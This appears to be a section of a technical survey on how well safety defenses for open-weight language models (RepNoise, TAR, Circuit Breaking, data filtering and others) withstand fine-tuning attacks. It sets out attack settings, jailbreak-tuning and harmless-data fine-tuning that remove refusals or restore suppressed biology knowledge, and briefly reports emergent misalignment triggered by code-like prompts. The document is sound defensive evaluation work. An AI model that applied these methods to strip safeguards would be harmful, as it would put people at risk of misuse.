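| Fine-tuning format | Tested with basic chat template | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| Basic chat template | 11.00 | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Alpaca wording | 8.08 | 46.42 | 1.00 |
| Safety prompt | 6.83 | 18.92 | 18.08 |

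In each column, the most harmful model is the one fine-tuned with the prompt format used in the test. In the right-hand column, where the test included the safety prompt, a model fine-tuned with that prompt throughout gave harmful replies to 18.08% of the questions, against 1.08% for a model fine-tuned without it. A plausible reason is that six passes through maths problems taught the first model to answer whatever followed the safety prompt. Lyu and colleagues say their understanding of the effect is quite limited.

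They recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards. This lowers accuracy only a little. With the safety prompt, accuracy on GSM8K was 30.00% under their method and 33.51% when the fine-tuning and test formats matched. But the method relies on the person who deploys the model to add the prompt. An attacker who has the weights chooses both formats and can leave the prompt out.

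Going by the same table, a tester who fine-tuned the model with the basic template and tested it with the safety prompt would have found the safeguard nearly intact, even though the same weights gave ten times as many harmful replies under the basic template.

Using the same format for fine-tuning and testing doesn't always give the worst result. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, on the same maths problems, the matched format was again much the worst in tests with the safety prompt (27.00%, compared with 4.50% for the other two). In tests with the basic template, however, the model fine-tuned with the safety prompt was the most harmful, at 36.25%, and the model fine-tuned with the basic template was slightly less harmful than the original. Matching the formats is therefore only a good first guess at the worst case.

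Like the template, the wording of the questions can make a defense look stronger than it is. Lyu and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 100 questions that open like a maths problem and end with a harmful request. When they mixed refusal examples into the fine-tuning data, the rate of harmful replies to direct questions fell from 11.00% to 0.25% with the basic template. On the maths-like questions, it fell only from 22% to 14%, still above the original model's 4%. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that the added refusals mostly protected the model against requests resembling the refusal examples.

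### Newer tests of the same effect

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used LoRA to train newer and smaller models from three families on Dolly's everyday instructions. They formatted the training data either in each model's chat template or as plain text, and always tested in the chat template. With ordinary fine-tuning, plain text left the Llama and Qwen models about as safe as before on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The chat template raised Llama's rate of harmful replies from 12.2% to 22.5%, and Qwen's from 17.7% to 31.9%. For Gemma, the chat template led to far more harmful replies than plain text on SORRY-Bench (53.2% against 28.7%) but fewer on HarmBench (13.3% against 20.4%).

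The models also learned less from plain-text training. Llama's score for following ordinary instructions rose from 19.8 to 24.3 with plain text and to 29.1 with the chat template. Perhaps what a model learns in one format, good or bad, carries over only partly to another. Budathoki and colleagues argue that the safer models weren't safer just because they followed instructions less well, citing a plain-text model that was both less useful and more harmful than one trained with the template. But they trained those two models by different methods, so the comparison doesn't rule out that explanation.

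They mainly studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". They conclude that the student's format drives the loss of safety, but their figures suggest that the large effect occurs only when both models use the chat template. On SORRY-Bench, the Gemma student started at 16.0% and reached 51.4% when both models used the template, but only 18.3% when the student alone used it.

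A tester who uses only the usual questions can also miss bad behavior that depends on the prompt format. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in many other situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure computer code and helpful, harmless conversations. On eight standard open-ended questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

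The team then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the training data. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were now misaligned, averaged over three seeds. Further training on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations did not reliably remove the behavior either. A model that gave clean answers to the standard questions could still give misaligned ones when the prompt contained cues from code.

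Dubiński and colleagues counted misaligned answers to innocent questions rather than compliance with harmful requests, and they weren't testing a defense against fine-tuning. Their result still matters for anyone who attacks a defended model and then tests it. If the attack data had a distinctive format, the ordinary test may be the least likely to reveal what the model learned.

After the fine-tuning attacks on TAR, Qi, Wei and colleagues scored the models with the plain question, no BOS token and the letter ranking. A score above 60% in that format shows that an attack worked. A score near 25% is less conclusive, because the attacked model might have done better with a chat template or a BOS token, as the first TAR model did before anyone fine-tuned it.

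## Can training on harmless or unrelated data undo a defense?

The attacks described so far mostly trained a model on the kind of material the defense was meant to suppress. Qi, Wei and colleagues also tried data without it. Training on a hundred harmless examples largely undid RepNoise, and training on ordinary biology texts largely undid TAR. They conclude that neither defense had removed the information it targeted. This conclusion is better supported for TAR than for RepNoise, and the best evidence for it comes from a later experiment with models that had never learned the material.

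### A hundred harmless examples

Qi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the released RepNoise model on two sets of 100 examples. The first set gives the model the persona of an "absolutely obedient agent". Its questions are all harmless, and each answer opens by agreeing to do what the user asked. The second set consists of harmless everyday instructions from Alpaca, selected because their internal representations resemble those of harmful examples. The selection method comes from *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), by Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson.

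Each attack made 25 passes through its data in batches of 64, or about 50 weight updates, and took less than half the computation of the 10,000-example BeaverTails attacks. The learning rates (0.00002 for the persona and 0.00005 for Alpaca) were no higher than rates that RepNoise had seemed to withstand. The team ran each attack five times and tested the models on BeaverTails, HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench. The defended model largely went back to answering harmful questions.

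The test format probably contributed. The team put the BeaverTails questions in the training data's template, so each question in the persona test came with an instruction to obey. Lyu and colleagues found that using the same format for training and testing often produces the most harm. Matching them is a fair security test, but the model might have behaved better without the persona prompt.

RepNoise's developers had already reported that it failed against harmful questions from a new source, so a failure on a different kind of data isn't very surprising. They designed it to stop *harmful* fine-tuning from making the model more compliant, so harmless data arguably falls outside that aim, but an attacker has no reason to use only harmful data.

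### Ordinary biology

For TAR, the team used its most reliable attack, with a 100-step warm-up and a cosine decay, and changed only the data, replacing the restricted biology texts with Pile-Bio Retain. This set of 42,426 biology texts represents the knowledge a defended model should keep. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio largely recovered with both the developers' trainer and Hugging Face's. The attack needed about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, nearly three times as many as with the restricted texts. One H100 would still finish it in under two hours at the speed assumed earlier.

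It is unclear how far TAR's training had preserved the model's knowledge of the Pile-Bio texts. The team attacked the second TAR model, and the developers had removed many biology texts from the retain data before training it. If the Pile-Bio texts were among those removed, nothing in the training was designed to preserve the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. That would be consistent with its garbled answer to "What is microbiology?". Fine-tuning on biology might then have restored the model's knowledge of the subject in general, including the restricted part.

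The subject of the data seems to matter. When TAR's developers fine-tuned a defended model on economics texts, its WMDP-Bio accuracy rose by only two points. The retain set contains texts from the same science as the restricted knowledge, so Qi, Wei and colleagues go too far in describing it as irrelevant to that knowledge.

### Removed or hidden?

The team's argument has three premises:

1. If a defense had removed the information about a subject, fine-tuning on data without that information could not restore the model's ability in the subject.
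2. The fine-tuning data did not contain the information.
3. The ability came back.

It follows that the model still contained the information in some form despite the defense. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

The second premise is doubtful for TAR. WMDP-Bio includes questions on viral vectors and on techniques for editing viral genomes. Ordinary molecular biology papers also discuss these topics, so some of the 42,426 texts may contain answers. Searching the texts for the content of the test questions would show how many do.

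The third premise is the problem for RepNoise, because the "ability" being tested is mostly willingness. The persona examples teach obedience, and an obedient model will attempt harmful requests as well as harmless ones. A model that had lost its knowledge of how to forge documents, for example, could still get a high BeaverTails score by giving a confident but useless answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that harmless data can remove the safeguard, but much weaker evidence about what information was left in the weights.

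The third premise may not hold for TAR either, since a higher WMDP-Bio score needn't mean more knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right this way. A model that answered those 405 correctly and guessed at random on the rest would score about 49%. TAR badly damages a model, so part of what the model recovers under fine-tuning could be test-taking skill.

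One result in the same paper looks like a counterexample to the first premise, at least if test scores are taken as a measure of ability. The researchers had a language model rewrite biology papers so that the technical content was false, then trained models on the rewritten papers. They expected this to suppress the restricted knowledge, but it often raised the scores of models that had never learned the material. False biology can't teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that the documents tuned the models to biology in general and helped them exploit patterns in the answer options.

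The conclusion still seems likely for TAR because other evidence supports it. The first TAR model had revealed some of its supposedly missing knowledge when the testers added a single token to the prompt, without any training. Jakub Łucki and colleagues reached a similar view of other unlearning methods in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). But the retain-set experiment lacks a control model that certainly never had the knowledge and was fine-tuned on the same texts. If that model's score also rose, the texts or the test would explain the recovery, and if it stayed low, hidden knowledge would be the better explanation.

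### Models that never learned the material

*Deep Ignorance* includes such a control for a different defense, keeping text about dangerous biology out of the training data. Its researchers, mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch this way.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist of 6,178, built from key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology documents. In the second, a small classifier could select which flagged documents to discard. In a test on labeled documents, the blocklist caught about 98% of the restricted ones, but around half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

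Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. The researchers removed every web document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the total. They tried two filters on the higher-quality material. The strong filter also removed everything the blocklist flagged, or 9.36% of documents. The weak filter kept flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless, and removed 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tests.

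To limit the effect of guessing, they mainly used the 868 WMDP-Bio questions left after removing the 405 easy ones. The unfiltered model scored 43.2% on these, the strong-filter model 34.7% and the weak-filter model 33.9%. They also ran a test without visible options, in which the model must assign the correct answer a higher probability than three wrong ones. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this test, while the unfiltered model scored 36.3%. These gaps are modest because even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge. The researchers had stopped increasing its training once it passed 50% on the full benchmark.

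For comparison, they applied Circuit Breaking to the unfiltered model. This defense trains small added matrices so that restricted text produces internal activations at right angles to the original ones, much like TAR's random mapping. A second version added latent adversarial training, in which the defender disturbs the model's activations to provoke the unwanted behavior and trains the model against it. The researchers left out TAR, citing the computation it requires and the earlier reports of damage, but they consider the second version similar to it.

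They then fine-tuned all the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The Circuit Breaking models quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models did not improve. If WikiText had contained the answers or taught the models to take tests, the filtered models should have improved too. The most natural explanation is that Circuit Breaking had hidden the knowledge rather than removing it from the weights. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for TAR by fine-tuning a filtered model on the same 42,426 biology texts.

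### How hard did anyone try?

The hostile attacks used the 24,453 biology documents themselves. Each run made two passes through them, or about 305 million tokens, in batches of 16 at a learning rate of 0.00002. Two of the four runs used full fine-tuning and the other two used LoRA. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the other defenses lasted.

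They compare their attacks with those in ten earlier papers that tried to recover dangerous biology knowledge from models with at least a billion weights. The table shows the largest value of each setting used in any experiment. The last column is the product of the two before it, and some of its entries may be too high because the largest batch and the longest run may not have been in the same experiment.

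| Source | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Batch size × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven other papers (highest values) | 1,273 | 64 | 1,570 | 12,736 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi, Wei and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The attacks on the filtered models ran for ten times as many steps as the attacks on TAR by Qi, Wei and colleagues, but processed only two and a half times as many examples. The entry for TAR's developers reflects their revised paper. The table lists the total length of each attack, and some of the earlier attacks ran well past the point where they succeeded.

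Attacks can differ in more than length, and the filtered models were tested with only one learning rate, one batch size and four runs, far less variety than TAR's developers tried. O'Brien and colleagues plot the mean and standard deviation over the four runs, which combines full fine-tuning with LoRA and hides the worst run. They say they tuned their attacks to be strong, and that such tests can give only a lower bound on the worst case.

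The combined-batch attack by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, which used other settings and trained on benchmark questions, needed only about 200 steps. The 10,000-step figure is therefore specific to one kind of data and one choice of settings.

### What filtering can't do

A model doesn't need to remember a fact if the user can paste it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding Circuit Breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses held when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem. It also notes that nobody had directly tested whether a model without the knowledge but with a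 search tool does as well on realistic tasks as a model with the knowledge. It might do worse, since human experts search better than novices.

Filtering training data also seems to keep out harmful knowledge but not the willingness to comply with harmful requests. The same researchers attacked two small chat models from another group, one of which had been trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of harmful answers. They suggest that a filter can remove precise facts because those come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to comply or to be rude can arise from almost any text. If they are right, filtering can replace the biosecurity version of TAR but not RepNoise, which is meant to keep a model from complying.

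### Challenges from 2026

The data an attacker needs may cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues say the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they think a good set of attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They also concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one long fine-tuning run against a Deep Ignorance model would cost about $50, if the attacker already had suitable data. They assume that 10,000 steps are enough to recover the missing ability, but the original Deep Ignorance paper reports resistance up to that point, so the real cost could be higher. A run three times as long would still cost only about $150.

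The team ran its own experiments on models that predict protein sequences. It removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on the removed sequences until they performed as well on viral proteins as an unfiltered model. Recovery cost more for larger models, and between $47 and $79 for the largest, which had 3 billion weights. Defending these models is harder than keeping dangerous biology out of text models, because the attacker can get the missing sequences from a public database and doesn't have to write any training data.

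Experiments on medical text are more favorable to filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and removed either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens within them. They report that filtering was about ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. However, token filtering weakened performance on medical text far more than document filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*. Before any attack, their largest token-filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

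Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model on filtered data but regularly interrupted the training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Neither filtered model had learned medicine in the usual way, yet one was far harder to teach, so slow relearning can't depend only on how much knowledge a model lacks.

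### What this means for an ordinary user

Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that users who fine-tune a model on harmless data, such as recipes or support tickets, can weaken its safeguards without meaning to. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) still cites that paper and the one by He, Xia and Henderson for the findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training and that the choice of examples matters.

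Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals in newer kinds of model, though the size of the effect varies widely. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models that take speech and other sound as input. Fine-tuning them on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreak attempts from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers had filtered the recordings by how close they were to harmful content, so that figure is nearer to a worst case than to an average one. Lyu and colleagues' maths problems, which were not chosen for their potential to weaken refusals, did far less damage with the basic chat template. The random seed also affects such results, but usually less than the choice of data does.

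The RepNoise experiment provides little evidence about this average case. Few people would train for 25 passes on an obedient persona, and a user's own data is unlikely to consist of the 100 Alpaca examples that most resemble harmful ones. A random sample of Alpaca would better test what happens by accident. TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues' test suite, includes fine-tuning on harmless data among its attacks.

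Whether harmless fine-tuning undoes TAR probably depends on the user's field. The economics result suggests that an economist could adapt a defended model without restoring much restricted knowledge. A company that trained the model on ordinary biology papers would be doing almost exactly what Qi, Wei and colleagues did with the retain set. It might restore the knowledge without noticing, because nothing in the training data would look suspicious and the model would get better at the company's task.

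A model with filtered training data looks like the safest choice for that company, at least against accidents, because fine-tuning on WikiText did not teach it what the filter had removed. But WikiText is a weak test for a biology company, because more specialized papers might teach the model some of that material. The company would also still have to check the model's refusals, because a model without knowledge of dangerous pathogens can still stop refusing to write threats or insults, which require no special knowledge.

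## How do defenses fare when attack settings are searched systematically?

In the re-tests of RepNoise and TAR, people chose a few settings to change at a time. An attacker can instead use software that runs an attack, scores the result, picks new settings and tries again. TamperBench, a test suite by Hossain and colleagues, applies this kind of search to many models and keeps the most damaging run for each. The search found an effective attack on every model, with or without a defense, though some defenses held against the weaker attacks their developers had anticipated.

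### Forty attempts per attack

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. Sixteen had no special defense. The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that their developers had released with a defense added: TAR, Circuit Breaking, LAT (latent adversarial training), ReFAT or CRL. ReFAT simulates the removal of refusals during defensive training. CRL pushes the representations of harmful prompts close together so that the model can't give detailed answers to them.

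The suite has nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA, to imitate accidental damage. Three use full, LoRA and multilingual fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers. Another three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusals). The ninth, an embedding attack, alters the model's internal representations as it runs without changing the weights.

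The team ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with one of the eight fine-tuning attacks, 6,720 in all. The trials varied the learning rate over a thousandfold range, the maximum number of steps from 16 to 1,024, the schedule (constant or cosine), the prompt format and, for LoRA, the size of the added matrices. A program called Optuna used the scores of earlier trials to pick settings for later ones, optimizing only for a higher StrongREJECT score. After the search, the researchers discarded every trial that had lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth of its original value, and reported the most harmful of the rest.

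Five invented trials illustrate the rule. Before the attack, the model answers 252 of the 560 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, or 45%. An attacked model can lose at most a tenth of that, or 4.5 percentage points, so it has to get at least 227 right.

| Trial | StrongREJECT score | MMLU-Pro questions right | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 250 | 44.6% | Yes |
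| 2 | 0.78 | 236 | 42.1% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.84 | 229 | 40.9% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.88 | 223 | 39.8% | No |
| 5 | 0.93 | 95 | 17.0% | No |

The reported score is 0.84, from trial 3. Trial 4 misses the limit by four questions, but its score would be reported if the limit were 20%. With no limit, the reported score would be 0.93, from a model that has lost most of its ability. In the real results, relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% also raised the scores, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

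Under this rule, the program can use many of its 40 trials on settings that wreck the model, because it optimizes only for harmfulness. The researchers then discard those trials. A search that accounted for the limit from the start might find more harmful attacks within it.

### What the search found

Each of the 21 models had a worst score above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90.

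A form of jailbreak-tuning called competing objectives produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84 across all of them. The other five harmful fine-tuning attacks averaged between 0.76 and 0.82, so the choice among these attacks made surprisingly little difference once the settings had been searched. The embedding attack scored much lower on the larger models. However, the team ran it with one fixed configuration, because each run took seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning attack, so its low scores may partly reflect the lack of a search.

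Harmless fine-tuning also weakened safeguards. On the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two harmless attacks averaged a score of 0.35. Each of the two scores comes from the most harmful of up to 40 attempts, so someone who fine-tunes a model once, with settings chosen to suit their task, would probably do less damage.

A low harmfulness score after an attack doesn't necessarily mean the safeguard is durable. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 under harmful attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but the two models refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. Scores after an attack also depend on how the model scored before it. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, one of the highest scores, but it had scored 0.64 before the attack.

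The effect of a developer's ordinary chat and safety training differed between model families. The trained Qwen3 models ended up slightly less harmful than their base models (0.76 against 0.84 on average at 4 billion weights), while the instruction-tuned Llama models ended up slightly more harmful. Except at the smallest size, the Llama models refused at least as often as their base versions, but they wrote better answers. Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it more useful to an attacker who has removed its refusals.

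The team also tested two larger models, with 30 trials per attack. Under harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Two models are a small sample, but neither appeared more resistant than its smaller counterpart.

### CRL and TAR under the search

CRL's worst score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the same Llama model without a defense, and both averaged 0.85 over harmful attacks. CRL did somewhat better under harmless fine-tuning, where it averaged 0.26 instead of 0.35, so it may be of some use against accidental loss of safeguards.

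TAR had a larger effect, lowering the worst score by 0.12, to about 0.76. After harmful attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model, so its lower score didn't come only from worse writing. The size of the benefit depends on the grader. The main results use a GPT-4o-mini grader that follows the StrongREJECT rubric. With a smaller model trained to imitate the rubric's scores, TAR averaged 0.41 under harmful attacks and the undefended model averaged 0.76.

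TAR greatly reduced the model's performance even before any attack. The TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give about 10%, while the undefended model and CRL both scored about 45%. Some of the loss came from the answer format, since 22% of the TAR model's responses gave no letter, often because the model wrote out an option instead. But when a language model graded the responses by their content, the score rose only to 24%. The other released defenses all scored at least 40%.

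This damage also makes TAR's resistance harder to interpret. Because its starting score is low, the limit of a tenth of that score is only 1.8 points, about the size of the sampling error. A harmful run that left the model's ability unchanged could therefore exceed the limit by chance and not be counted. The search also didn't vary warm-up, although a longer warm-up had made attacks on TAR's biosecurity model succeed consistently. For both reasons, the true worst case for TAR could be higher than 0.76.

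### Seven defenses, rebuilt

Hossain and colleagues also reimplemented seven defenses in the toolkit and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which gave them 21 more defended models to attack in the same way. Before attacking them, they checked that each reimplemented defense did roughly what its developers had described. One of the seven, RSN-Tune, looks for neurons that respond to harmful requests and trains only those to produce refusals.

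| Defense | The team's check of its own version | Result under the full search |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | After a LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B, the score was 0.03 instead of 0.18 | Average within 0.04 of no defense* |
| CRL | Success of a prompt attack fell from 15% to 5% | Average within 0.04 of no defense* |
| RSN-Tune | No benefit found, even with the developers' code | Average within 0.04 of no defense* |
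| SDD | Resisted fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples | Average within 0.04 of no defense* |
| CTRL | After a LoRA attack, the score was 0.37 instead of 0.58 | Average of at least 0.70 on the Llama models, with MMLU-Pro at 7% to 9% |
| T-Vaccine | Matched a published result against data with 10% harmful examples | Average of at least 0.70 on the Llama models, with MMLU-Pro at 7% to 9% |
| TAR | Average score over five attacks was 0.717 instead of 0.760 | Average fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |

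*On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. All averages are over the harmful attacks.

CTRL and T-Vaccine performed worst, leaving the Llama models below chance on MMLU-Pro and still easy to turn harmful. The training data or settings may have caused CTRL's low scores, though, because the same loss of ability appeared when the team fine-tuned on the same texts without CTRL's rewriting. T-Vaccine's developers measured usefulness after a user had fine-tuned the model for a task, so they may never have meant it to do well on a general test before that.

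These results are stronger evidence against the rebuilt versions than against the ideas behind them. The team mostly used the settings in the original papers, but it cut CTRL from 50 passes through the data to 5 and raised SDD's learning rate 40-fold after finding that the published rate had little effect. A developer could reasonably say that a better-tuned version would have done better. RSN-Tune's and CRL's developers could also object that they hadn't designed for this test, since RSN-Tune is meant to protect a model during harmless fine-tuning and CRL is meant to resist hostile prompts and embedding attacks.

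### The attacks that defenders had in mind

Several of these methods come from work on a different problem, in which a company sells fine-tuning as a service and wants the model to stay safe when a customer uploads mostly ordinary data with a few harmful examples. The full search is a much harsher test, so Hossain and colleagues ran a weakened attack, limited to 64 steps and to data that was 2% harmful. At the main search's batch size of 16, that is about 1,000 examples, about 20 of them harmful.

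The researchers tested two defenses in three stages. First, they ran 40 trials on the undefended model to find the most damaging version of the weakened attack. Next, they searched each defense's settings for the version that best withstood this attack. Finally, they searched again for attacks, both weak and strong, against the tuned defense. The last stage matters because a defense tuned against one attack could fail if the attacker changed only the learning rate.

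Tuning the defenses helped, in one case by a lot. On Qwen3-8B, it cut Booster's score under the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama-3-8B, the same defense improved only from 0.56 to 0.41. The other defense, a simplified version of TAR, improved from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of the six combinations of defense and model, the tuned version also reduced general ability less than the default did. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the loss on MMLU-Pro shrank from 14 points to 8.

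Against the full-strength LoRA attack, no version of either defense brought the score below 0.82.

The defenders have a point, because a score of 0.07 is close to complete protection, which would benefit a company that unknowingly fine-tunes on a few harmful examples. But the result may not hold for open weights, where an attacker can train for more than 64 steps and use more than 2% harmful data.

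The strong test is also not conclusive, because the team tuned both defenses against the weak attack. A defense tuned against the strong attack might do better, but testing that would take more compute. The simplified TAR is also a poor guide to the original, since it simulates only one update by the attacker and the original simulates 64.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a defense that prepares for stronger attacks by simulating attacks of up to 300 steps during training. Its developers tested it with different learning rates, losses and data orders. Among the older defenses they used for comparison, attacks with varied learning rates succeeded on average 68.3% of the time against Vaccine and 82.4% against Booster. Developers now running such checks themselves is a good sign, but outsiders still need to test their choice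 of attacks.

### What the search can miss

Reporting the highest of 40 scores biases the result upward. If 40 configurations all had a true score of 0.80 and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest measured score would average about 0.84. The team used StrongREJECT both to choose the settings and to report the outcome, so some of each maximum is probably luck. The bias affects defended and undefended models alike, so it shouldn't create a large gap between them, but it makes a difference as small as CRL's 0.01 meaningless.

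There is a larger error in the other direction, because the true worst cases could be higher than the reported ones. Forty trials cover very little of the space of possible settings, and the main search fixed the optimizer, the batch size and the data. In a side test on an undefended Llama model, adding two other optimizers to the search didn't produce a stronger attack, but a larger set of harmful examples did. This doesn't undermine the claim that every model has an effective attack, since a broader search could only strengthen that claim. But it matters a good deal when judging a defense that seems to have resisted, because a broader search might find an attack that works.

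Another harmfulness test might also rank the models differently. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, changes in the StrongREJECT score correlated with changes on three other tests of harmful responses: 0.71 for JailbreakBench, 0.66 for SafetyGap and 0.54 for Policy-Eval. The results mostly agree on which attacks do damage, but not closely enough for one test to replace another.

The study mostly covers models of up to 8 billion parameters and only tests safeguards based on refusal, so it can't be used to judge unlearning or the filtered training data of *Deep Ignorance*. It also doesn't settle how defenses do against attacks other than fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that such attacks also defeat some of these defenses.

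### Unlearning after sixteen updates

An earlier comparison, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, covers the missing case of unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then ran eleven attacks on the resulting models. Five attacks used only prompts, and six altered the model's weights or internal activations. The fine-tuning attacks were tiny, with at most 16 updates and 128 examples.

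To compare the methods before any attack, the researchers computed an unlearning score:

(accuracy lost on WMDP-Bio − utility lost) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − chance).

Utility here is a weighted average of scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and AGIEval, and the conversation test MT-Bench, which counts for half. A score of 1 means the method lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to chance without lowering utility. TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 42 points and utility by 38, so its score is (0.42 − 0.38)/0.45 = 0.09.

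| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after the worst tampering attack | MT-Bench (0 to 1) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Circuit Breaking | 26% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The methods that looked best before the attacks lost nearly all their protection in 16 updates or fewer. For six of the eight, a single update on a batch of 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. A model presumably can't learn much biology from 64 short texts, so most of the ability it showed afterwards must already have been in the weights, whether that was knowledge of biology or skill at picking the right option.

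TAR is again the exception, but the model it produces can again barely hold a conversation. Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable" for that reason. That seems slightly harsh, since most damaged models are still easy to repair and this one wasn't, at least not in 16 updates. But a developer would have little reason to release it.

Testers may not need every kind of attack. The study found that three underlying dimensions explained 89% of the variation in how much each of the eleven attacks improved each of 65 models, which suggests that many attacks reveal much the same weakness. Hostile fine-tuning differed from the other attacks, and its variants differed from one another, so a tester who shortened the list would be unwise to keep only one of these variants.

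### The same attack for longer

A search over many settings needs thousands of runs. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, used far fewer and focused on how long the attack lasted. They applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method adapted to harmful answers) to four models and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Every run used LoRA and made three passes through the same 9,000 harmful examples. The team measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run.

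In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at its release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, though a rise of only 0.01 would have counted as more harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the final scores of the six defended models were within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

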